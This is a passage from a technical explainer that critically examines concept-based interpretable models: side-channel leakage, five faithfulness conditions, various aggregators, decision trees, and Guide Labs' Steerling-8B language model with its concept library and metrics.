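All these figures come from a small dataset, with about 20 test slides in each round. GPT-4 extracted the labels for the tissue concepts from pathology reports. In a check of 20 reports, it agreed with a pathologist on mitotic activity only 70% to 75% of the time. Some of the experts may therefore detect concepts better than their scores indicate. Even so, a single concept accuracy for the whole network would have hidden the differences between experts, so developers of such networks need to test each module named after a concept.

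## Does the explanation match the computation behind the answer?

Even if every module detects exactly the concept in its name, an explanation built from the modules' outputs can still be wrong, because it may misdescribe how the network got from those outputs to the answer. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs break faithfulness down into five conditions, which they use to design a language model, Steerling-8B. The conditions apply just as well to image classifiers.

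| Condition | What it requires | Kind | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables in the explanation take part in computing the answer. | Causal | The "bone spur" output is on a branch that has no effect on the grade. |
| Agreement | The stated contributions predict what an intervention will do. | Causal | "Red border" supposedly adds 2 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by 0.3. |
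| Validity | Training covered the kind of altered state that the intervention creates. | Causal | A user sets an output to 50 that never exceeded 3 in training. |
| Interpretation | The name accurately describes what the variable encodes. | Semantic | "Red border" also responds to octagons. |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a set share of the score, and the explanation reports the rest. | Semantic | Named concepts supply a tenth of the score, and the explanation omits the remainder. |

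Agreement requires |Δ − Δ′| ≤ *ξ*, where Δ is the change in the score when someone alters a variable and reruns the model, Δ′ is the change that the explanation's numbers imply without a rerun, and *ξ* is a tolerance. Coverage counts as semantic because accurate names are of little use if the variables they describe hardly affect the score.

A leaking module can satisfy nativeness, agreement and validity and still fail interpretation. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender. If it adds 1.2 to a score, removing it lowers the score by 1.2, as the explanation implies. But some of that 1.2 is due to gender, although the variable is named only for sports. Interventions cannot reveal the leak, because they change the whole variable at once.

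### The older definition

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a prediction. Nobody had formally defined a model's "reasoning process", so researchers relied on assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out without endorsing. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model reasons similarly about two similar inputs if and only if it reaches similar decisions. A third, which underlies tests that delete the "important" words from a text, is that each word contributes independently of the others.

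Two concept networks can give the same answers and still need different explanations, contrary to the assumption about two models. In the earlier XOR example, a network that swaps 0 and 1 in both bits gives the same answers as one that reads them correctly, but their modules output different values, and an accurate explanation has to reflect that. The swapping network can meet all five conditions except interpretation.

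Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no explanation method would pass strict tests on every input, so they asked for faithfulness to be measured by degree instead of judged as "faithful" or "not faithful". The tolerance for agreement and the threshold for coverage provide such a measure. They also argue that faithfulness should be tested without human labels, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may well look wrong to a person. This advice is sound for the causal conditions but not for interpretation, because checking whether "red border" is the right name requires someone to say which signs have red borders.

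### A score made of contributions

An explanation is easiest to check against the computation when the aggregator computes a weighted sum. Suppose two concepts have weights of 2 and −1, and their modules output 0.9 and 0.2. Together they contribute 1.6 to the score. If the score also includes a further 1.5, no named concept explains that part.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
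| First concept | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Second concept | −1 × 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Unexplained term | – | 1.5 |
| Total | | 3.1 |

Setting the first concept to zero lowers the score from 3.1 to 1.3, a drop of 1.8, so the stated contribution matches the computation with a tolerance of zero. This holds only if the unexplained term stays at 1.5, and in a photograph that lacked the concept, that term might be different. If it were 0.9, the score would be 0.7, a drop of 2.4. The contribution of 1.8 is therefore the effect of editing the module's output, which may differ from the effect of changing the picture.

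The named concepts supply 57% of the total contribution (2.0 of 3.5) if signs are ignored, and 52% (1.6 of 3.1) if they are included. A coverage figure therefore means little unless developers state how they calculated it.

Coverage of one score also doesn't explain why that class won. Suppose a rival class has the same weights but an unexplained term of only 0.5, so its score is 2.1. Named concepts account for 57% of the winner's score and 80% of the rival's, yet they contribute the same amount to both. The winner's lead of 1.0 comes entirely from the unexplained terms. Explaining a choice between two classes requires comparing the contributions to both.

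### Why networks use side channels

An unexplained term usually comes from a side channel of unnamed units. Developers add side channels because concept lists are incomplete, and doing so can greatly improve accuracy. With only 22 bird attributes, Espinosa Zarlenga measured 47.6% accuracy for an independently trained bottleneck model and 73.3% for a model with 500 extra unnamed units.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, point out that a network may use a side channel even if its concept list is complete, because the aggregator is too simple to compute the answer from the concepts alone. Suppose the answer should be 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A weighted sum can't compute this, because if each concept raises the score on its own, both together raise it further, when it should fall. The side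 channel can help by carrying two extra numbers, one that is 1 when only the first concept is present and one that is 1 when only the second is. The aggregator can then add these two numbers to get the right answer.

In this example, the side channel carries the same concepts a user might want to edit. If only the first concept is present, the answer is 1. If a user sets that concept to "absent", the answer should change to 0. But the side channel still carries the 1 it computed from the image, so the answer stays at 1. Designs commonly leave the side channel unchanged during an intervention, as *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes for its own model.

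Correcting a module's output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, a knee x-ray might show no bone spur and have a true severity grade of 1. The module wrongly outputs 1 for "bone spur", which adds 2 to the grade. The side channel has learned to compensate for such mistakes and adds −1, so the predicted grade is right. When a radiologist corrects the module's output to 0, the side channel still adds −1, and the grade becomes −1. Agreement holds because the grade changed by exactly the 2 that the explanation implied, but validity fails because this combination of concept and side-channel values may never have occurred in training.

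Verghese and colleagues prove that such damage can be arbitrarily large even in models that very nearly meet Espinosa Zarlenga's two criteria for benign leakage. The criteria are that the side channel holds all the information about the answer that the concepts leave out, and that what each concept contributes to predicting the answer stays in that concept's own output.

In their bird experiments, they used models with 50 concepts each and a side channel, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With only the penalty on fully corrected inputs, described earlier, 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the average loss above its level with no corrections. Adding their penalty on harmful single corrections reduced this to 51.4%. The largest increase in loss along the way was small, averaging 0.0054 with one penalty and 0.0004 with both.

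### Measuring reliance on a side channel

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by making each prediction in two ways. The normal prediction uses the side-channel values for the image in question. The other averages over the side-channel values of the training images, so the image can affect the answer only through the concepts. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the percentage of images for which the two answers match. A score of 60% means that 40% of the answers change when the model doesn't use the image's own side-channel values.

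The score is an estimate from a sample of images. The inequality that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 test images at 95% confidence. Their example gives a margin of 2 points, which is too narrow.

In tests of several designs on photographs of celebrities and sums of handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when the digits fully determined the sum and the aggregator was flexible enough to add them. Evidently, a network can learn to use a side channel even when it could do the task without one.

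To discourage this, they add a penalty for differences between the two predictions. On the photographs, a model with a linear aggregator was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for the answer "young" belonged to unnamed units, whereas with it the large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty also made models respond better to corrections. But on the digit sums, models with linear aggregators were accurate only when they depended on the side channel.

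*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses another method, which switches off the whole side channel at random during training. The aggregator must then learn to predict from the concepts alone, and users can later switch off the side channel to get an answer based only on concepts. In Debot and Marra's tests, this method reduced models' dependence on the side channel only as far as was possible without lowering accuracy. Their own penalty let developers reduce it further by accepting lower accuracy.

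A high independence score does not guarantee that the explanation is right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no side channel, so it would score 100% no matter how much its modules leaked.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a side channel need not change how a model uses its named concepts. The model with 500 unnamed units was also trained to answer correctly when given the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest aggregator weights for each bird species with those of the independently trained model, and found that 4.31 of the five matched on average. Nearly as many matched as between two independently trained models with different random starting points (4.45). Without the extra training, only 2.01 matched.

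This is good evidence that the two models rank the named concepts similarly. It doesn't show how much of each score comes from those concepts, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful. That is reasonable if users can see how large the unexplained part is, as coverage requires.

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a network can learn to use corrected concept values better than it learns to detect the concepts. Success under intervention therefore cannot replace checking that each unit detects the concept it is named after. The experiment used an otherwise ordinary network with no concept loss, but training rewarded right answers when the true concept values overwrote 22 of its units. Correcting those units then improved the network's answers. The units' own outputs ranked images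 with the concept above images without it 81% of the time, compared with about 94% for models trained with a concept loss.

### Concept embedding models

In a concept embedding model, the extra information sits inside the modules themselves. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, *v*⁺ for "present" and *v*⁻ for "absent", and uses them to predict the probability *p* that the concept is present. The aggregator, a neural network, receives the mixture

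*p* *v*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *v*⁻.

If *v*⁺ is (1, 3), *v*⁻ is (0, −1) and *p* is 0.8, the mixture is (0.8, 2.2). A user who corrects the concept to "absent" sets *p* to 0, and the aggregator receives (0, −1). Training randomly replaces some probabilities with true values, so the network learns to respond to such corrections.

The two lists vary from image to image. For two species with black wings, *v*⁺ might be (1, 3) for one and (1, −2) for the other. Even if a user confirms the black wings in both pictures, the aggregator can still tell the species apart by the second number. Espinosa Zarlenga gives this as a reason these models can stay accurate and respond well to corrections. An intervention switches between the two lists without erasing the extra information in them.

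Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that concept embedding models favour accuracy over interpretability, although their designers presented them as a way to avoid that trade-off. The aggregator works with the lists of numbers that represent each concept, not with the probabilities that a person sees. The researchers found that extra information about the answer in these lists was the main source of the models' accuracy.

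The two sides partly judge different things. Random corrections during training help with validity, and the probability may accurately indicate whether its concept is present. But the name "black wing" does not fully describe the list that the aggregator receives, so interpretation fails. Agreement is also a problem, because the probability alone does not determine how much a correction will change the answer. These models are therefore more useful to people who want to correct mistakes than to people who want to know the reasons for an answer.

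### Comparing aggregators

Debot and Marra distinguish whether people can understand an aggregator's inputs from whether they can follow its calculation. A linear layer that copies the answer from one unnamed unit is easy to follow but doesn't explain the answer. A neural network that receives only accurate concept outputs has meaningful inputs, but people can't follow its calculation. Requiring a simple calculation can also make the answer harder to explain by leading the network to use a side channel.

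A weighted sum gives each concept a fixed effect on the score. In De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, one formula learned from nine animal attributes gives the score for "squirrel" as

4.45 grey + 2.33 solitary + 1.88 paws − 8.37 black − 5.63 hairless − 4.67 fierce − 3.83 plains − 1.70 flippers − 1.21 stripes + 0.46.

A grey, solitary animal with paws and none of the other attributes scores 9.12, while the corresponding formula for "deer" gives it −5.40. Anyone can work out how the scores would change if the animal were black. The nearest-centroid aggregator for road signs is just as easy to check, since it compares two signs by adding one term per concept.

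Logical rules such as "grey and paws and not black" are shorter, but one wrong concept output can make a whole rule fail. If 100 outputs are each right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all 100 are right only about 5% of the time. With 112 bird attributes, Concept Memory Reasoner, a rule-based model, identified the correct species 0.5% of the time, no better than guessing among 200 species.

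A formula can sometimes match the true relationship exactly. In one task, the network had to work out a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture, using its angle *θ* as a concept. A search through possible formulas found the correct one, 8 sin(*θ*) + 10. De Santis and colleagues measure a formula's complexity by counting its numbers, variables and operations as nodes. This formula has six nodes, and its average error was 0.46, the same as that of neural-network aggregators with 706 nodes. When they allowed only addition and subtraction, the error rose to 3.80, so a set of operations that suits the user may not suit the task.

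Kazmierczak and colleagues allow pairs of concepts to interact, because their scores often overlap. Their aggregator, CHOQOLATE, combines concepts into a few nodes using weighted sums that also include the smaller and the larger of each pair of scores. It reports each concept's average effect on a node. For example, let a node be

0.4*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.4 max(*a*, *b*).

Raising *a* from 0 to 1 raises the node by 0.8 if *b* is 0, but only by 0.4 if *b* is 1. The reported importance of *a* is the average, 0.6, so even an exact average can misstate a concept's effect on a particular image. Users can, however, delete a concept and all its interactions without retraining. When Kazmierczak and colleagues deleted misleading concepts, the results were about as good as those of methods that require retraining or labels for the misleading feature. With the concepts compressed into eight nodes, accuracy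 on 200 bird species was only 34.2%, though the best comparable method reached only 35.8%.

### Mixtures of simple predictors

Because a single simple formula may not suit every image, De Santis and colleagues train several formulas, called experts, and a selector that weights each one based on the image. With all 85 animal attributes, even a single linear expert matched the 97.6% accuracy of a network without concepts. The choice of aggregator mattered more on birds and when the concept list was short. The table gives accuracy, with the number of nodes in brackets.

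| Aggregator | Animals, 9 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 97.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 97.4% | 81.8% | 77.7% |
| One linear expert | 74.2% (1,119) | 68.6% (67,458) | 54.6% (12,539) |
| Two linear experts | 97.3% (1,926) | 70.0% (81,508) | 68.4% (18,413) |
| One set of logical rules | 74.1% (615) | 0.5% (557) | 53.5% (6,269) |
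| Two sets of logical rules | 96.5% (591) | 0.5% (1,769) | 61.0% (5,552) |
| One neural network | 74.5% (10,788) | 70.4% (7.6 million) | 56.1% (295,909) |
| Two neural networks | 96.7% (18,908) | 75.5% (9.9 million) | 75.4% (466,371) |

With nine animal attributes, a second linear expert raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3%. The single neural network reached only 74.5%, so the nine concepts lacked information that the task needed, rather than the linear formula being too simple. The selector supplied the missing information from the image.

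The selector is therefore a side channel. If two animals have identical values for all nine attributes, and one formula favours the first animal while another favours the second, the selector's choice of formula decides the answer. A person could follow every step of the chosen formula without learning why the network told the animals apart. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. Debot and Marra class the choice between rules in Concept Memory Reasoner as a side channel for the same reason, so their independence score could measure how much the choice matters.

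Simple experts still have an advantage over concept embedding models, because people can inspect every formula the model might use. But the formula for one answer is much easier to check than the whole model, since even one linear expert has over 22,000 weights with 112 attributes and 200 species.

### Trees

A decision tree's explanation of an answer is the series of tests that led to it, for example "upward triangle: yes; exclamation mark: yes". To predict the effect of an intervention, a person changes one module's output and follows the tree again. This is easy in a small tree but laborious in a random forest.

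Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Models use trees in which each branching point has its own concepts. To build the trees, they average CLIP's image features for each class and repeatedly merge the most similar groups of classes. A language model then names the groups and proposes concepts. The trees in the main experiments had four branching points.

| Images | Tree: accuracy | Tree: concepts per class | Flat model: accuracy | Flat model: concepts per class |
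|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.59% | 7 | 90.93% | 58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.29% | 55 | 70.98% | 184 |
| Birds | 65.68% | 109 | 65.13% | 358 |

The flat model, LaBo, selected from the same candidate concepts but made all the selected ones available to every class. The tree was slightly more accurate than LaBo and used far fewer concepts per class. A linear classifier using the same image features but no concepts reached 94.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 71.68% on birds.

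Wang and Paschke also replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases. On CIFAR-10, a flat model was then 89.20% accurate and the tree 76.46%, so the tree depended more on having suitable concepts. This is because the tree has few concepts at each branching point. When each branching point received as many random phrases as the whole flat model had, the tree did about as well as the flat model. On bird images, the tree was still 47.08% accurate with random phrases, so much of its accuracy there did not depend on what the concepts meant.

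Deeper trees make each decision narrower, but mistakes accumulate. If each of three decisions is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole path is right 86% of the time. The concepts along the path can also be wrong. For example, "orange streaks" was active for a photograph of a belted kingfisher that had no orange streaks. The path correctly shows which scores led to the answer, but one of those scores does not match the photograph.

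### How a module detects its concept

Madsen and colleagues say that meeting all five conditions does not make a model fully transparent. The conditions apply to chosen variables and their effects on the answer, and the computation that produces those variables can remain a black box. In the road-sign classifier, the output "red border: 0.95" comes from a network with about 11 million parameters. The aggregator shows how the 0.95 affects the choice of sign, but the explanation does not show how the network computed it from the pixels.

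Developers could divide a concept into smaller ones, for instance by detecting the digit 8 as two loops, one above the other. Debot and Marra mention designs that make concept prediction partly interpretable. But a network still has to turn pixels into the first named concept, and people can check that step only by testing it. A module meant to detect red borders may pass every test on daytime photographs but respond to something else at dusk, and the explanation would look the same.

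## Can modules be tied to concepts in a language model?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final linear layer turns that list into a score for every token that could go there. The bird classifiers described earlier chose among 200 species, but a language model may choose among 100,000 tokens at every position, on any subject, so a list of 112 attributes would explain very little of what it writes. Developers have nevertheless built language models around named concepts. This section starts with the easiest case, models that only sort texts into classes.

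### Sorting texts into classes

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) adapt the label-free image method, described earlier, to text. They ask ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and get 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A second model turns each concept and text into a list of numbers, and the similarity between a concept's list and a text's list serves as the label for that pair. Asking a language model about each pair instead would take 267 million questions for the dataset with 560,000 texts and 476 concepts.

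The next step is to correct the concept scores that serve as labels. Each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT proposed it. A text's score for a concept is set to zero if the score is negative or the text is in a different class. A pretrained language model and a new concept layer then learn to reproduce the corrected scores, and a linear aggregator with few non-zero weights computes the class.

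| Texts | Ordinary model | Concepts, uncorrected labels | Concepts, corrected labels | Concepts labelled by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 94.62% | 90.12% | 94.07% | 92.70% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 97.78% | 93.12% | 98.06% | 95.34% |
| News, 4 classes | 95.08% | 90.09% | 94.53% | 89.72% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 99.17% | 98.31% | 99.28% | 98.43% |

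With corrected labels, the concept models stay within 0.6 points of the ordinary model and beat it on two datasets. Without the correction, they are less accurate than the models in the last column on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues describe them as significantly better. The models in the last column were also at a disadvantage because the language model had labelled only 1,000 texts per dataset.

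The correction raises accuracy by putting the answer into the concept labels. Suppose a film review praises the acting but is negative overall, and "superb acting" is a concept for positive reviews. The correction sets the concept's score for this review to zero, which wrongly labels the review as not praising the acting. A unit trained on such labels learns to detect praise for the acting only in positive reviews, so using "superb acting" to explain why a review was classified as positive is partly circular.

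People rated how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most, and compared the explanations of different models. The concept models' average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier methods. But the first test could easily miss a unit that also responds to the class, because the texts that most activate "superb acting" would be positive reviews that praise the acting either way.

### From sorting text to writing it

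Sun and colleagues also converted models that write text. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, write that this version has an unnamed path beside the concept layer, and that adversarial training removes information about the concepts from that path. In this kind of training, a second network typically tries to recover the concepts from the path, and the path is trained to prevent this. Sun and colleagues report that the converted models perform as well as ordinary ones, that users can steer the models' text through the concept units, and that a chatbot of this kind can detect toxic requests.

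The concepts are few and broad, though, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. Knowing that the next sentence is about sport narrows down its words only slightly, so the unnamed path has to supply nearly all the remaining information. Removing the named concepts from that path keeps the two kinds of information separate, but doesn't increase how much information the named concepts carry.

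### A library of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues wanted a library broad enough to cover almost any text given to a language model. They split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. They used the language model Mistral Small to give each chunk 10 to 15 short tags for its subject, purpose and tone. For example, a passage about a fishing trip in a Pokémon cartoon received the tags "anime", "storytelling" and "fishing-techniques".

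This produced 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar ones, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. Mistral Small named the rest, and the team merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. Most describe content, and about 80 describe tone. A smaller network then learned to assign the concepts and labelled 11 billion chunks of training text. The list of concepts therefore existed before the main model, though no person wrote it.

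To test whether the concepts mean anything to people, the team showed nine annotators the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. The annotators judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts averaged 2.72 at most, so the annotators weren't approving every plausible name.

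These ratings show that the names suit the clusters. The labels on the training text are less reliable. Mistral Small rated how clearly each concept was present in the chunk labelled with it, with 3 meaning "moderately present". The original tags averaged 3.62, but the labels predicted by the smaller network averaged 2.94. On small samples, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

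### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on these labels. During training, some of the tokens are hidden and the network learns to fill them in. It writes text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block with every token hidden.

A concept module sits between the main network and the final linear layer. It splits the hidden state *h* into three parts:

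*h* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*.

The known part *k̂* comes from the library, where each concept has a direction (a list of 4,096 numbers) and a detector whose output lies between 0 and 1. The module multiplies each direction by its detector's output and adds up the results. The unknown part *û* is the same kind of sum over 101,196 further unlabelled concepts, which the network has to find itself. The residual *ε* is whatever remains.

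The final layer is linear, so each token's score is the sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The first two can be split further into contributions from individual concepts. Each concept contributes its detector's output multiplied by the effect of the concept's direction on the token's score. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position, so an explanation has at most 160 concept contributions.

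Training combines four losses with equal weights. The language-modelling loss is the usual −log *p*, applied to each hidden token. The concept loss penalises wrong predictions of which concepts a chunk contains. The labels don't include a concept's position in the chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the detector outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three hidden tokens, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64.

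The other two losses train only the unknown part. To compute the reconstruction loss, the team subtracts from *h* the known part that the true labels would give, and penalises the squared distance between *û* and the remainder. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't encode the same things. As with concept whitening, removing correlation can still leave some dependence.

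None of these losses stops a known concept's detector from carrying extra information. The language-modelling loss may even encourage this leakage, as the task loss does in joint training. Madsen and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the predicted known part with one computed from the true labels. This also protects the final layer from the detectors' poor predictions early in training. The probability of replacement starts at 1, as in independent training, and falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main training run. It reaches 0 by the end of a shorter second run, because the finished model must work without labels.

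Lowering the probability too early weakened the match between concepts and their directions. In trials with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, the team measured how well the tokens favoured by each concept's direction matched the concept's name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score rose to about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5, but stalled near 2.6 when it fell to 0. Benchmark results were the same either way.

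A network could also achieve a low language-modelling loss by sending everything through the residual. The reconstruction loss discourages this by training the unknown part to capture whatever the known concepts miss. Residual dropout also discourages it by setting some of the residual to zero at random during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the second. Dropout worsens the predictions of a network that relies heavily on the residual, so training pushes the network to use the concepts.

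### Exact sums and arbitrary concepts

Madsen and colleagues describe the division of each score into contributions as exact. Arithmetically it is, but the residual is by definition *h* − *k̂* − *û*, so

*k̂* + *û* + (*h* − *k̂* − *û*) = *h*

whatever the known and unknown parts are. If someone replaced all 33,732 directions with random ones, the contributions would still add up to the same score. Exactness is therefore no evidence that the concepts matter.

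The contribution metric gives better evidence. It ignores signs and divides the combined size of the known and unknown contributions by the combined size of the known, unknown and residual contributions. Another test is to remove the residual and see what remains. The table applies both to four made-up ways of splitting a score of 3.0 among the three contributions.

| Case | Known | Unknown | Residual | Contribution metric | Score without residual |
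|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts dominate | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Unknown concepts dominate | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Random directions | −4 | 2 | 5 | 55% | −2 |
| Large parts that cancel | 20 | −20 | 3 | 93% | 0 |

The metric is highest in the last case, even though the two concept parts cancel out and the residual alone produces the output. Removing the residual exposes the problem in that case and in the one with random directions. Neither test can tell the first two cases apart, because both tests treat known and unknown concepts alike.

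For Steerling-8B, the contribution metric was 87.6% after the second training run and 89.3% after further training to follow instructions. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. That makes a division like those in the last two rows unlikely, at least for the tasks in those benchmarks.

The residual still matters during training. Guide Labs' earlier article *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* described a stricter design in which "every prediction must go through concepts". When Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters with no residual, its contribution metric was 100% by construction, but its predictions were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% with the residual.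 They therefore kept the residual.

Madsen and colleagues report that known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6% of the output, but they don't report the share for known concepts alone. The 87.6% could come mostly from known concepts, as in the table's first row, or mostly from unknown ones, as in the second. There are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, and they are trained to supply whatever the known concepts leave out, so the combined share could be high even if the library of known concepts were poor. The share for known concepts alone matters more than any other figure for judging the explanations, and it should be easy to calculate, since the model computes the two parts separately.

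People can name the unknown concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents 50 examples. These names are post-hoc explanations and need the same checks as the names researchers give to units in ordinary networks.

### Changing what the model writes

Interventions can show whether a concept's direction does what its name implies, but only if they leave the residual unchanged. In the table's first row, deleting the known part lowers the score from 3.0 to 1.2. If the residual were then recalculated from its definition, it would rise from 0.3 to 2.1 and restore the original score.

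Madsen and colleagues mainly tested a different intervention, steering, which adds a concept's direction to the hidden state in several layers before the concept module. They steered towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and, separately, on its quality. They combined the two average ratings using the harmonic mean, which is high only if both averages are high. For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt.

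| Training completed | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | None | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Main run | Prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main run | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Second run | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but made the text worse. After the main run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly the team added their directions. The team links this problem to less frequent concepts. Hidden states altered by steering never occurred in training, so the intervention failed the validity condition for faithfulness.

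The second run therefore included four short training phases. In these, the team added a concept's direction at tokens that expressed the concept, and trained the model to detect the concept there and to favour words typical of it. In a separate trial, this training improved steering and left benchmark results almost unchanged. However, the steered model's overall score in the table is only about equal to the score from prompting the earlier version.

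These results are good evidence that the directions can push text towards their concepts, partly because the team trained the model to respond that way. They are weaker evidence about why the model writes what it does without steering, because an added direction passes through several layers, which can change its effect in ways that the list of contributions doesn't show. A more direct test would delete one concept's contribution from ordinary predictions and check whether the text changes as the concept's name implies. For example, deleting "law" from an account of a doctor's court testimony should make legal words less likely without affecting medical ones.

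Deleting a concept by subtracting its direction can make seemingly unrelated tokens more likely, because the direction raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. When the team subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, publishing words became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The team now lowers only the scores of the tokens that a concept favours. This gives better control over the text, but it no longer simply removes the concept's contribution from the sum.

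### The four interpretability metrics

Madsen and colleagues track four metrics: the contribution metric, the concept and independence losses on new text, and the alignment score, which measures how well the tokens a direction favours match the concept's name.

| Metric | After main run | After second run | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
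| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Contribution (higher is better) | 85.1% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| Alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

Even a detector that ignored the text could have a low concept loss, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. In tests, the labelling network assigned about eight concepts per chunk, so a detector that gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs also report an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text, which is more informative. Chance is 50%, so the detectors have clearly learned a lot. However, the labels come from another network, so good scores show that the detectors agree with that network, not necessarily with people.

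The alignment score has a similar weakness, because Mistral Small both named the concepts and judged whether the tokens fit the names. The independence loss got markedly worse with instruction training, so the known and unknown parts overlapped more in the version meant for conversation. No metric in the table measures whether a known concept's detector carries information beyond the concept's name, so leakage could be substantial without affecting any of them much.

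### Accuracy and scale

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, 1.2 trillion in the main run and 150 billion in the second. The concept module makes up about 4% of its parameters. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six models of similar size, released between 2023 and 2025, whose training took 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% over seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the other models' mean of 57.8%. Their averages ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B.

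The gap was wider after instruction training. On six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%, a relative difference of 26%. Neither comparison shows how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training data, amount of computation and, in most cases, basic design, and the team did not train an 8-billion-parameter version without concepts.

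A more controlled comparison used smaller models, with main networks of about 10 million to 6 billion parameters. The team trained diffusion models and ordinary models that predict one token after another, both with and without the concept module. For each of four amounts of computation, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a curve relating that loss to computation. The lowest loss was proportional to the computation raised to the powers below.

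| Type of model | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| One token after another | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative power means a faster fall, so these results give no evidence that the penalty from using concepts grows with scale. The faster fall is probably not a benefit of the concepts, though. The library has a fixed size, so the concept module makes up about 89% of the smallest model and leaves little room for anything else. This limitation shrinks as the models grow, which makes the curve steeper.

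Madsen and colleagues conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset over three orders of magnitude of computation. But the computation budgets they list for the matched models span only a factor of 17 without concepts and 31 with them. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget in that comparison. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was 2.72. This fairly close prediction shows that models with concepts scale predictably, but not how much better an equally large model without concepts would have been.

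All four interpretability metrics improved with computation in the small models, though individual models varied widely around the trend. Steerling-8B had a contribution of 87.6% and an alignment of 3.77, slightly worse than the 91.5% and 3.87 the curves predicted. Its independence loss of 1.55 was better than the 2.16 predicted by a curve based on computation alone, but worse than the 0.62 predicted by a curve that treats model size and amount of data separately. So it is too early to extrapolate this metric to much larger models.

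Guide Labs released the model but not its training code. Outside researchers can study the contributions and interventions directly, but they would find it much harder to repeat the training comparisons.

### Whole blocks with a named function

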